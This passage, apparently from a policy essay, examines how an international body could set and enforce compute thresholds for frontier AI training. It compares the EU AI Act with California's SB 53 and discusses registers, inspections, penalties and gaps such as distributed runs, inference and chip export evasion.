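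In a sudden danger, a small committee could lower the threshold immediately for 60 days, after which the change would lapse unless the members confirmed it. The director of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission has a similar power to close a fishery, but that decision rests on reported catches, which every member can examine. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous might come from a single company or intelligence service, so the committee might have to act on a claim that most governments could not check. The committee should not be able to renew its own decisions, because it could then keep a temporary limit in force indefinitely.

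A formula would avoid repeated votes. Members would approve it once, and the threshold would then change every few months without a new objection window. But choosing a formula is as political as choosing a number, because the threshold depends heavily on what the formula follows. If it followed the size of the largest training runs, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years of fivefold annual growth. If it followed efficiency, and the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, the threshold would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of 225.

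The formula based on large runs would keep the number of licences small, but the number of dangerous models it misses would grow each year. The one based on efficiency would continue to catch dangerous models, but it would also cover a growing number of small developers. Both need data that companies may not publish or may have an interest in distorting. Grok 4's training run, for example, is the largest known, but a competitor may have done a larger one without disclosing it.

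### What a national law would need

Each member's law should require an agency to turn every new threshold into a domestic rule by a fixed date, to avoid a repeat of the methyl bromide case.

Two existing laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, supply some of the rest. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and sets stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

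| What the law needs | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre register | None | None |
| Licence before training | None, but developers must notify the Commission | None, but large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Inspection powers | The Commission can demand documents and examine models | None |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
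| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Protection of secrets | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Companies may redact what they publish |

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. An international body could set a single deadline by vote, since a warning from one country may help the others only if it arrives quickly.

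The missing register would be the hardest part to add. Belfield describes American rules that required companies to report large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. The rules rested on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a statute would have been harder to undo. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, but many have little to do with AI, so the register should cover only sites with many AI chips. Most of the information could come from a few firms, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. They also rent much of it out, and ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should have to identify their customers.

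Licensing could develop in stages. In Belfield's plan, developers at first notify the government of planned runs. Later they have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they need approval. Regulators could also require independent tests before a model's release. Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, and they do them once or twice a year. That argument is weaker for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would also cover smaller developers.

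Inspectors would need access to the data centres as well as the paperwork. Wasil and colleagues explain that, under the chemical weapons treaty, international inspectors can begin a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice and the host state cannot refuse. An AI treaty with the same power would require each country to give foreign inspectors a right of entry in its national law.

Companies would object that inspectors could steal their methods. The United States rejected a proposal to verify the biological weapons treaty partly for this reason. Belfield describes a less revealing check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation. The law should also make it a crime for inspectors to pass on what they see.

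Fines alone may not deter a large developer. Belfield expects the cost of a frontier training run to reach billions of dollars, and SB 53's maximum fine would be 0.1 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run. A government would have more influence if it could stop the run, withhold the licence for the next one, or prevent the developer from buying more chips.

### Where the design fails

Military computing could undermine the body even if no state formally objected. If the treaty exempted it and the United States classified a quarter of its compute as military, coverage would fall from 100 to 82 per cent. States have occasionally let rivals inspect military sites. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons let American and Soviet inspectors permanently monitor some of each other's facilities. But such access can end. Wasil and colleagues also describe how Russia halted inspections under the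 later New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

National registers could miss a training run that is distributed across countries. A developer could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among eleven data centres, each of which would perform less than 10^25. The threshold must therefore apply to the model's total compute, wherever the developer trains it. If the sites are in several countries, regulators can calculate that total only by sharing confidential records about customers. Developers may also have commercial reasons to spread runs over more sites, as Epoch AI notes, so the practice alone would not be evidence of cheating.

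The threshold also does not count inference, the computation that a model performs when people use it. More inference can make a model more capable at difficult tasks and lets a company run more copies at once. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is a theoretical capacity, and in a test with one model a leading chip reached only about half the predicted rate. Still, a register that recorded only peak operations would miss much of the increase. A separate limit on inference would be hard to justify, because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users.

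If a licensed developer publishes a model's weights, others can adapt the model with far less compute than the threshold for a licence. Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The Institute for Progress considers distillation a key reason why Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones.

States outside the body could host whatever its members prohibit. American export controls suggest that it would be hard to stop them with Belfield's proposed limits on chip imports. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it that May. Companies in Singapore could keep buying advanced chips without a licence and renting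 computing power to Chinese customers. A new rule began requiring licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two other countries only in autumn 2026.

The United States also wants to sell chips. Reuters reports that it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If access to chips were the main reward for membership, the body would depend on American trade policy, and Washington could use export licences to influence how other members voted.
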